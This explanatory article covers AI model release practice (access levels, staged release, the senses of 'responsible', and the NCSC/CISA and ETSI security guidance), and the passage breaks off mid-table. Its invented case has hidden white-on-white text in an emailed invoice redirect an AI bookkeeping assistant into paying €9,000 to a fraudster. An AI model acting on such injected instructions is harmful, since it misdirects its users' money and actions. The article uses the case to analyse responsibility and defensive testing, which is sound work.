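# Responsible release of AI models: what the phrase means and what it requires

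## What is decided when an AI model is released?

An AI model is released when people outside the organisation that developed it can use it, directly or through a product. The developer (some guidance calls it the provider) may open a chatbot to the public, sell other companies access to the model, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. Developers, governments and standards bodies broadly agree that releases should be responsible, but they disagree about what that requires, partly because "release" covers several decisions that a developer can make separately and at different times.

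### Models, weights and systems

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of many small calculating units connected in layers. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, software runs the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other examples and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The developer stores the trained weights in files, and anyone who has those files can run the model and alter it.

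Most users only use a model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI products. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Developers add these parts to make a model more useful and safer. For instance, a filter that blocks harmful requests is usually part of the system, so a person who downloads only the weights gets the model without the filter.

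### A bundle of choices

At a 2024 workshop held by Mozilla and Columbia University, researchers and companies examined which parts of an AI system a developer could open. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) lists datasets, code and weights at the model level, and adds the user interface, system prompts (standing instructions that shape how the model responds) and telemetry (records of use) at the system level. It puts documentation, safeguards and licences in a separate layer because a developer can attach them to any of these parts. A developer can therefore publish the weights without publishing the training data, and can use a licence to forbid certain uses of weights that anyone may download.

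*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) groups the pieces of an AI system by what outsiders could do with them. Access to the model lets people query, adapt or study it. Documentation, details of the training data and test results help them analyse its risks. Training code and configuration settings help them build a copy. The groups overlap, since the training data is useful for both risk analysis and copying. Developers hold back material for risk analysis because of concerns about privacy, consent and intellectual property, and material for copying because of concerns about competition and misuse.

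The developer also chooses who gets access, when, and with which safeguards, or measures that limit harm from the model. Some safeguards are built into the model's weights, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others operate outside the model, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, limits on the number of requests, and checks on who may open an account.

A release can also include documents about the model. A model card describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and safety features. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, published with the model. Solaiman describes the format as a blend of model cards and datasheets, which document how a dataset was created. Many of the results in a system card come from evaluations. A security evaluation tests whether someone can attack a system, manipulate it or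 make it leak information, for example by hiding instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. Some people also use the term for tests of whether the model could help an attacker harm somebody else, for example by writing malicious software. In red teaming, which can be used for either kind of test, people or programs act as adversaries and search for failures.

### Levels of access

Solaiman's gradient has six levels, which she drew from publicly known releases between 2018 and 2022. The developer's ability to see, change and withdraw the model shrinks from the closed end to the open end, though unevenly.

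Nobody outside the developer can use a **fully closed** model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Solaiman gave Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as examples of models that the public had heard of but could not use. The developer sees all use and can alter or delete the model at will, but no outside researcher can examine it.

In a **gradual or staged release**, the developer gives access in steps and uses the time between them to look for misuse and study possible harms. Unlike the other levels, this one has no fixed amount of access, so what the developer can see or withdraw depends on what it has released so far. A leak can also disrupt the plan. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman found no standard length for the stages,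 though she thought that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

With **hosted access**, the model stays on the developer's servers and people use it through a website or an app. The developer can log users' requests and the model's responses, change the model or its filters for everyone at once, close an account, or shut the service down. Meta shut down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days of its launch, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

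**Access through an API.** An application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can still track traffic, slow it down, or cut off a customer. It knows less about the end users, because they reach the model through an operator (the organisation that builds the model into its own product). According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers that sell to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, disclose that they lack information about how heavily their customers use the models and for what. Withdrawing the model is also more disruptive, because it breaks products that others have built. Some APIs let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), while the altered weights stay on the developer's machines.

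When a model is **downloadable**, outsiders hold the weights and run the model on their own computers or on rented ones. The developer cannot see what they do with it, recall the copies, or make anyone adopt a better version that it publishes later. Users can disable the filters. A licence gives the developer only weak legal control, because it can hardly enforce the terms against uses it cannot see.

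In a **fully open** release, the developer also makes the training data, code and documentation available to anyone. It gives up no further control, since it had already lost the ability to track the model at the previous level. Outsiders can now study how the model was made, and perhaps rebuild it.

Developers lose the most control when they go from offering API access to releasing downloadable weights. Before that point, they can restrict any form of access to approved users and revoke the approval later. Solaiman warns that restricting downloads to approved users is unreliable, since an approved user can pass the files on.

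Other scales divide the range differently. Bengio and colleagues use seven levels, omit staged release, and split API access according to whether customers can fine-tune the model. They also place the language model BLOOM one step short of fully open because its licence forbids certain uses. Solaiman knew about the licence but counted BLOOM as fully open. Careful readers can therefore place the same release at different levels, so a label such as "open" needs to come with a list of what the developer published.

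Permission to use a model does not guarantee the means to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model with published weights, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even in a compressed form. The processors alone cost at least $200,000 at early 2025 prices. People can use a chatbot on a free website without such hardware, so a closed model may reach far more people than an open one. But the hardware requirement is not a dependable safeguard, because users can rent processors, and *Beyond Release* also describes small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 that run on a personal computer.

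### How "staged release" changed its meaning

The phrase comes from 2019, when OpenAI published four versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, starting with the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI staged the release so that findings from the smaller versions could inform decisions about the larger ones. Each stage made a more capable set of weights permanently public.

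Most leading developers later kept their weights private, and the meaning of "staged release" shifted. *Staged release*, an undated forum post, contains one of the few attempts to define the term. It argues that the term has no precise definition for a model available only through an API, but that it means releasing narrowly at first and using that period to notice and fix problems. The developer might start with few users, a weaker version, or some functions switched off. Typically, one model runs on one set of servers while more users are given access.

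Google's description of its own practice, quoted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, fits this newer sense. Google may test a model internally, then release it to trusted outside testers, then to a small part of its user base. It may also phase the release by country and language, with further testing before it admits users under 18. Seven of the developers in the index disclosed their release stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar routine from software engineering, the canary release, for AI systems that change often. The operator increases exposure gradually, and automatic triggers, such as a leakage alert or an unusual pattern of tool use, return the system to its earlier version.

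The older sense is still used in a modified form, with stages of openness instead of stages of size. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists the staged release of weights separately from the gradual release of access. In a staged release of weights, the developer first offers the model through an API and later publishes the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. In a gradual release of access, the model stays hosted throughout, and the developer can update or shut down every instance. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recommends the staged release of weights for video generators, with beta tests or hosted fine-tuning first to reveal how people misuse them. A developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed a longer sequence that begins with research papers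 and ends with the weights.

A promise of "staged release" offers more protection when a developer hosts the model than when it publishes the weights. A developer that finds a problem while widening hosted access can reverse the last step, but after publishing the weights it can only decline to take the next one.

The need for staged release is disputed. The forum post argues that most releases advance only slightly on what people already have, and that a developer that tests thoroughly, monitors use and blocks misuse gains little from going slowly. It concedes that no developer did all of this very well, and part of its argument is that there were no warning signs of dangerous capabilities at the time. That part is now dated, because Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully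 help novices make biological weapons.

### Internal use and updates

A developer can use a model internally without releasing it. Its engineers may use the model to write code or run experiments for months before any customer sees it, and some models are never released. The terminology varies, but "deployment" often includes internal use, while "release" requires users outside the company. Bengio and colleagues instead use "model release" to mean giving others access to the base model, through weights or an API, and "system deployment" to mean putting a finished product into use, inside or outside the company.

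On Solaiman's gradient, a model that its developer uses heavily and a model that sits idle both count as fully closed, although they pose different risks. Gipiškis and colleagues list, among the sources of risk, a system that breaks out of the isolated environment in which its developer trains or tests it. Checks that begin at release come too late to prevent this kind of harm. Outsiders also struggle to judge such risks because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, they know especially little about the systems that AI companies use only internally.

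Developers keep altering systems after release, by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to new sources of information, and abilities can build up over successive updates without a full retraining. Solaiman regards a fine-tuned model as a new model, but her timeline of releases counts only base models. Version numbers are a poor guide because developers choose them, so it is more useful to look at what changed. If the weights changed, the earlier test results are for a different model. If the weights stayed the same but the system gained a web browser or permission to run code, it can do things the earlier tests may not have covered. Either change can matter as much as a new release.

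### One model, four releases

Suppose an invented developer, Norrland, finishes a model named Heron in January and takes four decisions over the year.

| Norrland's decision | Safeguards and documents | What Norrland can still do |
|---|---|---|
| March: 30 security firms get API access under contract | Full logging, no fine-tuning; a private test report | See every request, cut off any firm |
| April: Heron opens to the public as a chat app | Filters, user accounts, monitoring; a system card | See use, change the filters overnight, close the app |
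| June: Heron replaces the older model inside a coding assistant with a million users | The assistant's existing filters, plus a new ability to run code; a short change notice | See use, switch back to the older model |
| September: Heron's weights go online for download | Trained refusals, which users can remove; a licence and a model card | Publish a newer version and ask people to use it |

Norrland could truthfully announce each of these steps as the release of Heron. The coding assistant reaches a million people on the day of the switch. It has an ability that the April chat app lacked, and the switch is the least documented of the three public steps. The April system card, however thorough, describes Heron with filters and monitoring that the September copies lack.

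## What does "responsible" mean when it describes a release?

Norrland could call each of Heron's four releases responsible, but whether the claim was true would depend on what Norrland meant by the word. "Responsible" can mean that the company caused something, had a duty to do something, must pay for damage, deserves blame, or has earned people's trust. A developer can be responsible in one sense but not another. Lawyers and philosophers separated these senses long before anyone applied the word to AI.

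### The senses of the word

In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about an invented sea captain to distinguish the senses of "responsible". As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts held him legally responsible for the deaths, and his career showed that he had never been a responsible person. English speakers follow the story without effort even though the meaning changes with nearly every sentence, so they can easily miss the same shifts in a company's announcement.

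*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI. Porter and colleagues start from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and show that each part can vary. The actor may be an AI system, a person or an institution. The occurrence may be a decision, action or omission by people, the corresponding output (or missing output) of a machine, or a consequence such as an injury. "Is responsible for" can have four senses: causal, role, legal liability and moral. Porter and colleagues leave out the captain's sanity, which Hart called capacity-responsibility, because they assume it in the people they discuss.

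RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* has a similar list of five senses. Academic papers often credit the list to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, though the declaration was the joint work of four British project teams that met in July 2023. Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, reproduces the list in a chapter on AI in warfare, with a question for each sense. The causal question is what made an event happen. The moral question is who is accountable or answerable for it, and the legal question is who is liable. The role question is whose duty it was, or is, to do something about it. The virtue question is how trustworthy the person or organisation is. Porter and colleagues discuss virtue separately from their four senses, which seems reasonable because virtue describes an actor's character and does not need a particular occurrence to complete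 the formula.

### A release that ends in harm

Suppose Norrland also sells access to Heron through an API. It first tests whether instructions hidden in a document can redirect the model, and finds that they do in 4 of 1,000 attempts. It publishes the figure in Heron's system card and tells operators to have a person confirm every payment. Brask, an invented bookkeeping service, builds Heron into an assistant that reads customers' emails and pays their invoices. After two months, Brask removes the confirmation step because customers find it slow. A fraudster then emails a bakery an invoice with an instruction in white text on a white background, and the assistant sends €9,000 of the bakery's money to the fraudster's account.

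Norrland is causally responsible for the loss. Porter and colleagues count an actor as responsible in this sense if it was *a* cause, even a minor one. They suggest using the NESS test from legal theory, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Here the set includes the hidden text, a model that sometimes acts on such text, and an assistant that can pay without asking. Without the model, the other conditions would not have led to the payment. Brask and the fraudster are also causes under this test, which does not rank them. Calling an actor a cause in this sense is not a criticism, although many people hear it as one. NHS England advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues reply that causing a harm is necessary for blame but never enough.

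Role responsibility consists of the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Norrland's role plausibly includes testing the model, fixing what it can and warning operators about the rest, and on these facts it did much of that. Whether it did enough depends on what a developer's role contains, which the published security guidelines are meant to specify. By Porter and colleagues' criteria, a fair role assignment is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If Norrland told its head of testing both to certify Heron as secure and to have it on sale by Friday, her role was badly designed, and whoever designed it bears some of the fault for a missed flaw.

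Norrland may well escape legal liability. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, the bakery would have to show that Norrland owed it a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss falls within the scope of the duty. The published figure and the advice to operators would help Norrland deny a breach. The API contract is between Norrland and Brask, so it gives the bakery little to rely on. Norrland could still be liable under product liability rules, some of which don't require negligence.

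Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. Attributability means authorship. An actor is the author of an event if it helped cause the event, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Norrland meets all three conditions, since nobody forced it to sell access to Heron and its own tests had shown that the attack sometimes works. The bakery can therefore fairly ask Norrland for its reasons. Accountability means that others may justifiably respond with resentment, blame or a demand for an apology. It requires that the author also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people generally expect. Norrland can point to its warning, so it owes the bakery an explanation but perhaps not an apology. Brask, which had the warning and removed the safeguard anyway, has a much weaker defence.

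The requirement of choice can excuse even people closely involved in a harm. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a crewless cargo ship loses its radio link to the shore and collides with another vessel. The remote operator is not morally responsible for failing to send a steering signal, because she could not have sent one. She may still have to answer for not raising an alarm, if she had a way to do so.

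Porter and colleagues describe responsibility in the sense of virtue as a matter of character, including reliability, integrity and care for people who will bear the risk. A single incident is little evidence of character, so observers would need to see how Norrland behaves over many releases, especially when caution costs it money.

The table compares the original case with two slight variations that change the verdicts. In one, Norrland finds the weakness and leaves it out of the system card. In the other, it skips the test, and by luck nobody attacks its customers.

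| Sense | Tested and warned; bakery loses money | Found the weakness and kept quiet; bakery loses money | Never tested; nobody harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes, with Brask and the fraudster | Yes, with Brask and the fraudster | There is no harm to have caused |
| Role | Duties largely met | Failed to warn operators | Failed to test |
| Legal liability | Doubtful | More likely | None for harm, though a regulator might penalise a broken rule |
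| Moral authorship | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the decision to skip the test |
| Moral accountability | Weak case for blame | Strong case for blame | Some blame, for carelessness |
| Virtue | Slight evidence in favour | Evidence against | Evidence against |

Devitt's definitions of fault fit the last two columns. A reckless actor foresees harm and does nothing, while a negligent one does not consider the probable harm. Norrland was reckless when it kept quiet and negligent when it skipped the test.

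A developer has to decide on a release before anyone knows how it will turn out. If "responsible release" describes that decision, it can only refer to the duties the developer carried out and the care it took. If it meant that no harm followed, the lucky Norrland in the right-hand column would qualify. After an accident, however, the public usually asks about cause, liability and blame. A company that answers "we released the model responsibly" is talking about its duties, while the public asked about the damage, so the company and its critics may both be correct.

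The formula also doesn't specify to whom the actor is responsible, as Porter and colleagues acknowledge. That question is central to the Edinburgh declaration. On Devitt's account, the declaration holds that responsibility is best understood as a relation between people and institutions, made up of the duties of care that the public rightly expects. Norrland has a contract with Brask but has never heard of the bakery. It could treat its paying customers impeccably while neglecting everyone else to whom it may owe something, including people who will never use Heron.

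### Responsible people or responsible systems?

"Responsible AI" is also ambiguous because it can describe either the people who make a system or the system itself. Tollon and Vallor (2025) find both uses in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a history of the field from a programme based at the University of Edinburgh. The internal principles that Google, Microsoft, IBM and other companies wrote from 2017 onwards set out how the companies themselves would behave. People who write technical standards, or who try to verify that AI products work as promised, often want the product itself to have responsible characteristics. Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, in *Unravelling Responsible AI*, ask whether such efforts are meant to build responsibility into AI systems, and so transfer accountability to them, or to design and deploy the systems responsibly. They suggest replacing "responsible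 AI" with phrases such as "AI made responsibly".

"Responsible release" describes something people do, but the phrase becomes ambiguous when a developer offers the model's good behaviour as proof that the release was responsible. A developer could publish the weights of a model that has a high rate of refusals in tests, in a form from which anyone can strip the refusals. The model that Norrland gave the security firms in March might have behaved badly, but the release could still have been responsible if its purpose was to let the firms study the model's failures.

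Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can be responsible for a task but not for a moral or legal duty. They assume that only moral agents and legal persons can have such duties. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, and most philosophers deny that AI systems are moral agents, for reasons that range from a lack of consciousness to a lack of understanding. Porter and colleagues give a different reason, which is that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does and so is not a voluntary actor. To have a task, a system only needs someone to assign it a function. Heron's task in Brask's assistant included paying genuine invoices and disregarding instructions hidden inside them. Heron failed at that task, for which it was responsible much as a valve is responsible for releasing pressure.

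This way of speaking lets investigators record which component failed without implying that the component deserves blame. The argument depends on the claim about voluntary action, which some philosophers would reject. They treat moral agency as a matter of degree and would assign part of the responsibility to a sufficiently sophisticated system.

The main objection is the practical risk that people who get used to calling a system responsible will stop looking for the people behind it. According to an essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, "autonomous behavior" can seem like a final explanation for a chain of failures even though it identifies no one responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Deconstructing ‘Responsible AI’*, criticises the label for presenting AI as if it were a person and argues that such systems are "responsible in name only". Porter and colleagues also warn that companies could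 talk of transferring moral duties to a machine to avoid their own.

Blame can also fall on the person closest to the failure. Researchers call a worker who absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system a "moral crumple zone", and one who absorbs the legal liability a "liability sink". Porter and colleagues cite the case of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck and killed in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. In the bakery's case, the person at risk of taking the blame would be a Brask employee who had glanced at the day's payments and noticed nothing odd.

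The objection is sound when an explanation covers only the machine, but it does not show that it is wrong to speak of a system's tasks. "Heron failed to disregard the hidden text" is a useful sentence in an accident report if the next sentences name who gave Heron that task, who knew how often it failed, and who let it make payments anyway.

### How often people leave the word undefined

Two literature reviews, about six years apart, found that authors seldom explain what they mean by "responsible". Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI and grouped their content under eleven principles. Responsibility appeared in 60 of the documents, as many as avoidance of harm did. Only transparency and justice appeared in more.

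Despite this apparent agreement, Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines rarely defined responsibility or accountability. Some called for people to act with integrity. Others called for settling who was legally liable, in advance if possible, and a few stressed the duty to blow the whistle. They variously named developers, designers, institutions or "industry" as the responsible party. They differed on whether AI systems should be held accountable as humans are or whether only humans could ever be ultimately responsible. The figure of 60 also needs care because it counts mentions of accountability, liability and integrity as well as responsibility, so a document about paying compensation and one about professional honesty would both have been included.

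Reyes-Cruz and colleagues searched four academic databases for peer-reviewed literature reviews about AI that used the word "responsible" or "responsibility", were written in English, and were published between 2013 and May 2024. Their study appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. After removing duplicates, they had 555 papers. Two researchers checked each title and abstract, with a third to settle disagreements, which left 149 papers. Closer reading reduced these to 25 and then to 12.

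Five of the 12 papers did not define or explain responsible AI and assumed that readers knew what it involved. Across the set, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues identified five meanings of "responsible": accountability when something goes wrong, an organisation's commitment to society, a set of principles and practices for building AI, the proper use of AI by the public, and the motives that lead people to follow the recommended principles. Several papers used "responsible" interchangeably with "ethical" or "trustworthy", and the phrase "using AI responsibly" often came with little or no explanation. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen, in which only 5 of 254 papers specifically addressed the definition.

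The five meanings overlap only partly with the philosophers' list. Principles and practices resemble role responsibility, and commitments and motives resemble virtue. Accountability covers both legal liability and blame. Plain causal responsibility is missing, perhaps because no one would state as a principle that they are among the causes of what happens next.

Both studies are limited as evidence about releases. Twelve reviews are a small sample, drawn from fields as different as dentistry, auditing and engineering education. Jobin and colleagues examined guidelines that predate ChatGPT. Neither team studied the announcements and system cards in which developers call particular releases responsible. Still, the findings show that neither the research literature nor the guidelines give the word a standard meaning, so a developer who uses it cannot rely on one to fill in what the announcement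 leaves out.

### The same adjective in computer security

The computer security field has already had a long dispute about the word "responsible". A researcher who discovers a flaw in a company's software can report it privately and wait for a repair, or publish it at once. Publication warns users and pressures the company, but it also helps attackers. By the early 2000s many people in the industry called the private route "responsible disclosure", which made a researcher who published early irresponsible by definition, however long the company had left its customers exposed.

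The dispute intensified in 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, published a flaw in Microsoft Windows five days after reporting it. Attackers soon exploited it, and critics called him irresponsible. Google's security team answered that some companies had used the idea of responsible disclosure to delay repairs, sometimes for years, and that this was irresponsible too. It proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. Within days Microsoft announced that it would replace the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". It still wanted researchers to report flaws privately and work with the company on timing. It said the new name was meant to take some of the emotion out of the debate and return attention to protecting users.

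The change did not end the disagreement, because "coordinated" implies a preference for cooperation with the company, and some researchers still prefer immediate publication. But the word describes a procedure, so outsiders can check when the researcher reported the flaw, when the company replied, and whether the two agreed on a date. People could go on arguing about whether 60 days was too long without first judging anyone's character.

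The debate about AI models has a similar problem, because each side can define "responsible" in a way that assumes what it needs to prove. If "responsible release" comes to mean hosted access with filters and monitoring, then anyone who publishes weights is irresponsible by definition, before any discussion of risks and benefits. Supporters of openness can likewise call it irresponsible to keep an influential model where independent researchers cannot examine it. Terms such as "hosted", "staged" and "open-weight" avoid this problem because they describe what the developer did without implying that it was right or wrong.

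The parallel is weaker in other respects. Disclosure involves two known parties, the finder and the software company, who can coordinate. A release has no obvious second party, so a developer could coordinate with outside testers, operators, a government agency or rival companies, and each choice would produce a different process. The aim of a release is also less definite. In disclosure, the finder and the company work towards a repair, after which publication does much less damage. Some of a model's dangers are harder to repair because they come from the same abilities that make it useful, and a developer cannot patch weights that others have downloaded.

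Software companies used "responsible" to criticise outsiders who published too early, whereas AI developers mostly use it to praise themselves. The word therefore does less to silence critics in the AI debate, but readers have more reason to ask for evidence, because the company judging the release also profits from it.

For these reasons, "coordinated release" would be a poor replacement. A closer equivalent would describe what the developer did, for example "tested by two outside firms, then opened to business customers for six weeks before the public launch". That wording is clumsy, but someone could check whether it was true.

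### Is the vagueness useful?

There is a serious case for defining the word loosely. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues suggest that principles may be broad on purpose, because many ethical questions about AI have no single correct answer and different people are vulnerable in different ways. A strict definition written for chatbots might fit a medical system badly. Tollon and Vallor write that the term appeared in 2017 as a reassuring label for research at AI companies and large consulting firms, then merged with older terms from universities, governments and charities, such as "AI ethics" and "trustworthy AI". In their account, the history of these shared ideas includes deep disagreements, but also fruitful collaboration and some consensus about what society should expect from AI. Companies, officials and campaigners can meet even though each understands the word differently, and they might never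 do so if they had to agree on a definition first.

Critics reply that the word is vague enough to make almost any conduct look respectable. Tollon and Vallor call this danger "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. A company can adopt a narrow definition that suits its interests and reassure the public that experts have the risks under control. Jobin and colleagues report a related suspicion that businesses may use voluntary principles to present a social problem as a technical one or to avoid regulation.

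We can test this charge on Norrland, which will publish Heron's weights in September. Norrland can call the release responsible because it has a set of principles, because it attaches a model card, or because the licence tells people to use the model responsibly. All three claims are true, and each matches a meaning of "responsible" that Reyes-Cruz and colleagues found in the literature. But Norrland could make all three without having checked what Heron can do once somebody has removed its refusals. A developer could probably find some meaning of the word to fit even a very careless release.

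The two sides are partly talking about different uses of the word. A vague word does little harm in the name of a research programme or a conference, where people meet to work out what it should require. But a company that announces it has released a model responsibly is judging a specific decision, and that judgement needs a standard the release could fail to meet. Open ethical questions do not remove that need. Norrland could admit that nobody knows exactly how much testing is enough and still report how much it did, what it found, and why it considered that sufficient.

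Events since ChatGPT's release also weaken the claim that shared language holds a coalition together. Tollon and Vallor report that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter (now X) all disbanded responsible-AI teams after the commercial race in generative AI began. They blame competition, and a better definition would probably not have saved the teams. Companies also abandon precise promises. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI weapons or applications likely to cause harm. The part about weapons was specific enough for outsiders to see what Google had given up, whereas a company that has promised only to be responsible can change almost everything it does without withdrawing the promise.

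## What does release guidance require before a model goes out?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from 16 other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. One item in the guidelines is headed "Release AI responsibly", and much of it later went into a British code of practice and then into a European standard. All three documents call for security testing before release, but none specifies a result that the model has to achieve.

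### "Release AI responsibly"

The item is two sentences long. Under the first, developers should release a model, application or system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation such as benchmarking and red teaming", and should be clear to users about known limitations and potential failure modes. Benchmarking means running a fixed set of tests and comparing the scores. The second sentence refers readers to a list of free testing tools, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Microsoft's Counterfit.

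In a parenthesis in the item, the agencies describe other tests, such as those for safety or fairness, as out of scope. They still expect developers to carry out those tests, but leave it to others to describe them.

The agencies are mainly concerned with attacks on AI systems. An attacker might make a model's predictions less accurate, get it to perform unauthorised actions, or extract sensitive information. Norrland's test of whether hidden text could redirect Heron fits this concern well. A test of whether Heron would help a criminal write malicious software fits less well, although the next item in the guidelines calls for controls against malicious use.

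NCSC and CISA call cyber security a "necessary precondition" for safety, privacy, fairness and reliability. This is reasonable, because an attacker who controls a system can undo its other good qualities. But security alone is not sufficient. Even if Norrland showed that nobody can hijack Heron, Heron could still give dangerous medical advice to people who use it as intended.

### What the item leaves to the developer

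The guidelines partly explain what "appropriate" means. The agencies ask developers to model the threats to a system by working out who might attack it, how, and what damage would follow. Developers should treat a security risk as critical if an attack could cause, for instance, widespread physical damage, a significant loss of business operations or a leak of confidential information. An assistant that pays invoices therefore needs more thorough testing than one that suggests names for pets. The agencies do not say how much more, and they set no minimum number of attacks, hours or testers.

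Leaving out a fixed list of tests makes sense because the guidelines cover every kind of machine learning, and tests written for chatbots would be of little use to a bank that trains a fraud detector. Attackers also invent new methods, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. Without one, however, two developers can do very different amounts of testing and both describe it as appropriate.

The guidelines also do not specify who should judge the results. They address the developer as "you" and urge managers, decision-makers and "risk owners" to read them, but they do not say which of these people should approve a release, or whether the person responsible for sales may do it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), it requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: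 overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An outsider could at least ask the company who held each responsibility when it released the model.

The item also doesn't specify what should follow from a bad result. The word "effective" describes the evaluation it requires, not the developer's response. Arguably, an evaluation is effective only if someone acts on it, and the guidelines do tell developers to reduce risks where possible. For the risks that remain, they tell developers to inform users and advise them on secure use. They don't describe any finding that should lead a developer to withhold a model.

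Norrland reported that Heron failed against hidden instructions 4 times in 1,000. If the figure had stayed at 400 in 1,000 after Norrland tried to fix the weakness, the company could still claim to have followed the item by publishing it just as prominently. The guidelines are stricter for companies that buy AI components than for those that sell them. Buyers should be ready to switch to an alternative for their most important systems if a component does not meet their security criteria.

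Another part of the guidelines complicates the requirement to be clear about limitations. It tells developers to protect their assessments, including information about unsafe capabilities and failure modes, because an attacker could use them. Brask needs to know that hidden text sometimes redirects Heron, but it does not need the exact wording that works best. The developer has to decide which details are a useful warning and which would help attackers, and it may be tempted to withhold results just because they are embarrassing.

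### Responsibility further down the supply chain

The guidelines also use "responsible" in other ways. NCSC and CISA say that society will get the full benefit of AI only if people develop and operate it in a "secure and responsible way", and they want staff trained in "responsible AI practices", but they define neither phrase. They use the word more precisely when discussing supply chains, where it refers to the duties of a role.

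The agencies note that fewer and fewer products have a simple supply chain, where a provider builds and maintains the system and a user enters input and reads the output. This is because companies build on one another's models, data and services. Users, including companies that add someone else's model to their product, often cannot see enough or do not know enough to judge the risks. The agencies therefore want component providers to take responsibility for the "security outcomes" of users further down the chain.

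This duty is larger than the one in the release item. A developer can finish testing a model and listing its limitations before release, but outcomes depend on what other people do with the model afterwards. Norrland tested Heron and warned Brask, and the bakery still lost €9,000.

The agencies then describe a more manageable duty, which is that providers should build in protections where they can and make the most secure setting the default. Where providers cannot remove a risk, they should tell users what risk they and their own users are accepting, and advise them on using the component securely. Norrland disclosed the risk and gave advice on secure use. A strict reader might still ask why it only recommended that a person confirm payments, when it could perhaps have supplied a confirmation step switched on by default.

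The guidelines also tell providers to state which aspects of security their users are responsible for. This is sensible, since only Brask can decide which of its employees may approve payments. But a provider could use this instruction to shift difficult duties to customers who, according to the agencies, are poorly placed to carry them out. Brask is also a provider, because it offers the finished assistant under its own name, and the guidelines do not specify how the two companies should divide the work.

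### From guidelines to a European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) states more clearly which duties fall on developers and which on operators. The government consulted on the plan in 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed it. It published the voluntary code on 31 January 2025, intending the text to become the basis of an international standard.

It submitted the work to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, one of three bodies that the EU officially recognises for setting European standards. ETSI first issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. In December it published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223. The letters EN mark a full European Standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting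 standards of their own. After the standard came out, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, reported that the government would soon update its code to match.

The code and the standard dropped the word "responsibly" from the heading. Their corresponding principle is "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation", and it belongs to the development phase instead of the deployment phase. They also dropped the word "effective", but added numbered provisions that specify who has to do what, and how strictly.

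The strictness depends on two verbs. The UK government defines "shall" as marking a requirement of the code and "should" as marking a recommendation. Since the code is voluntary, a "shall" does not force anyone to do anything. It means that an organisation cannot truthfully claim to follow the code if it ignores the provision. An organisation that ignores a "should" can still make the claim. ETSI uses the verbs in the same way, and its drafting rules forbid "must" except in quotations. These are the standard's main provisions on testing:

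| Provision | Who | Verb | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | shall | Ensure that all models, applications and systems go through testing, as part of a security assessment, before release to operators or end-users |
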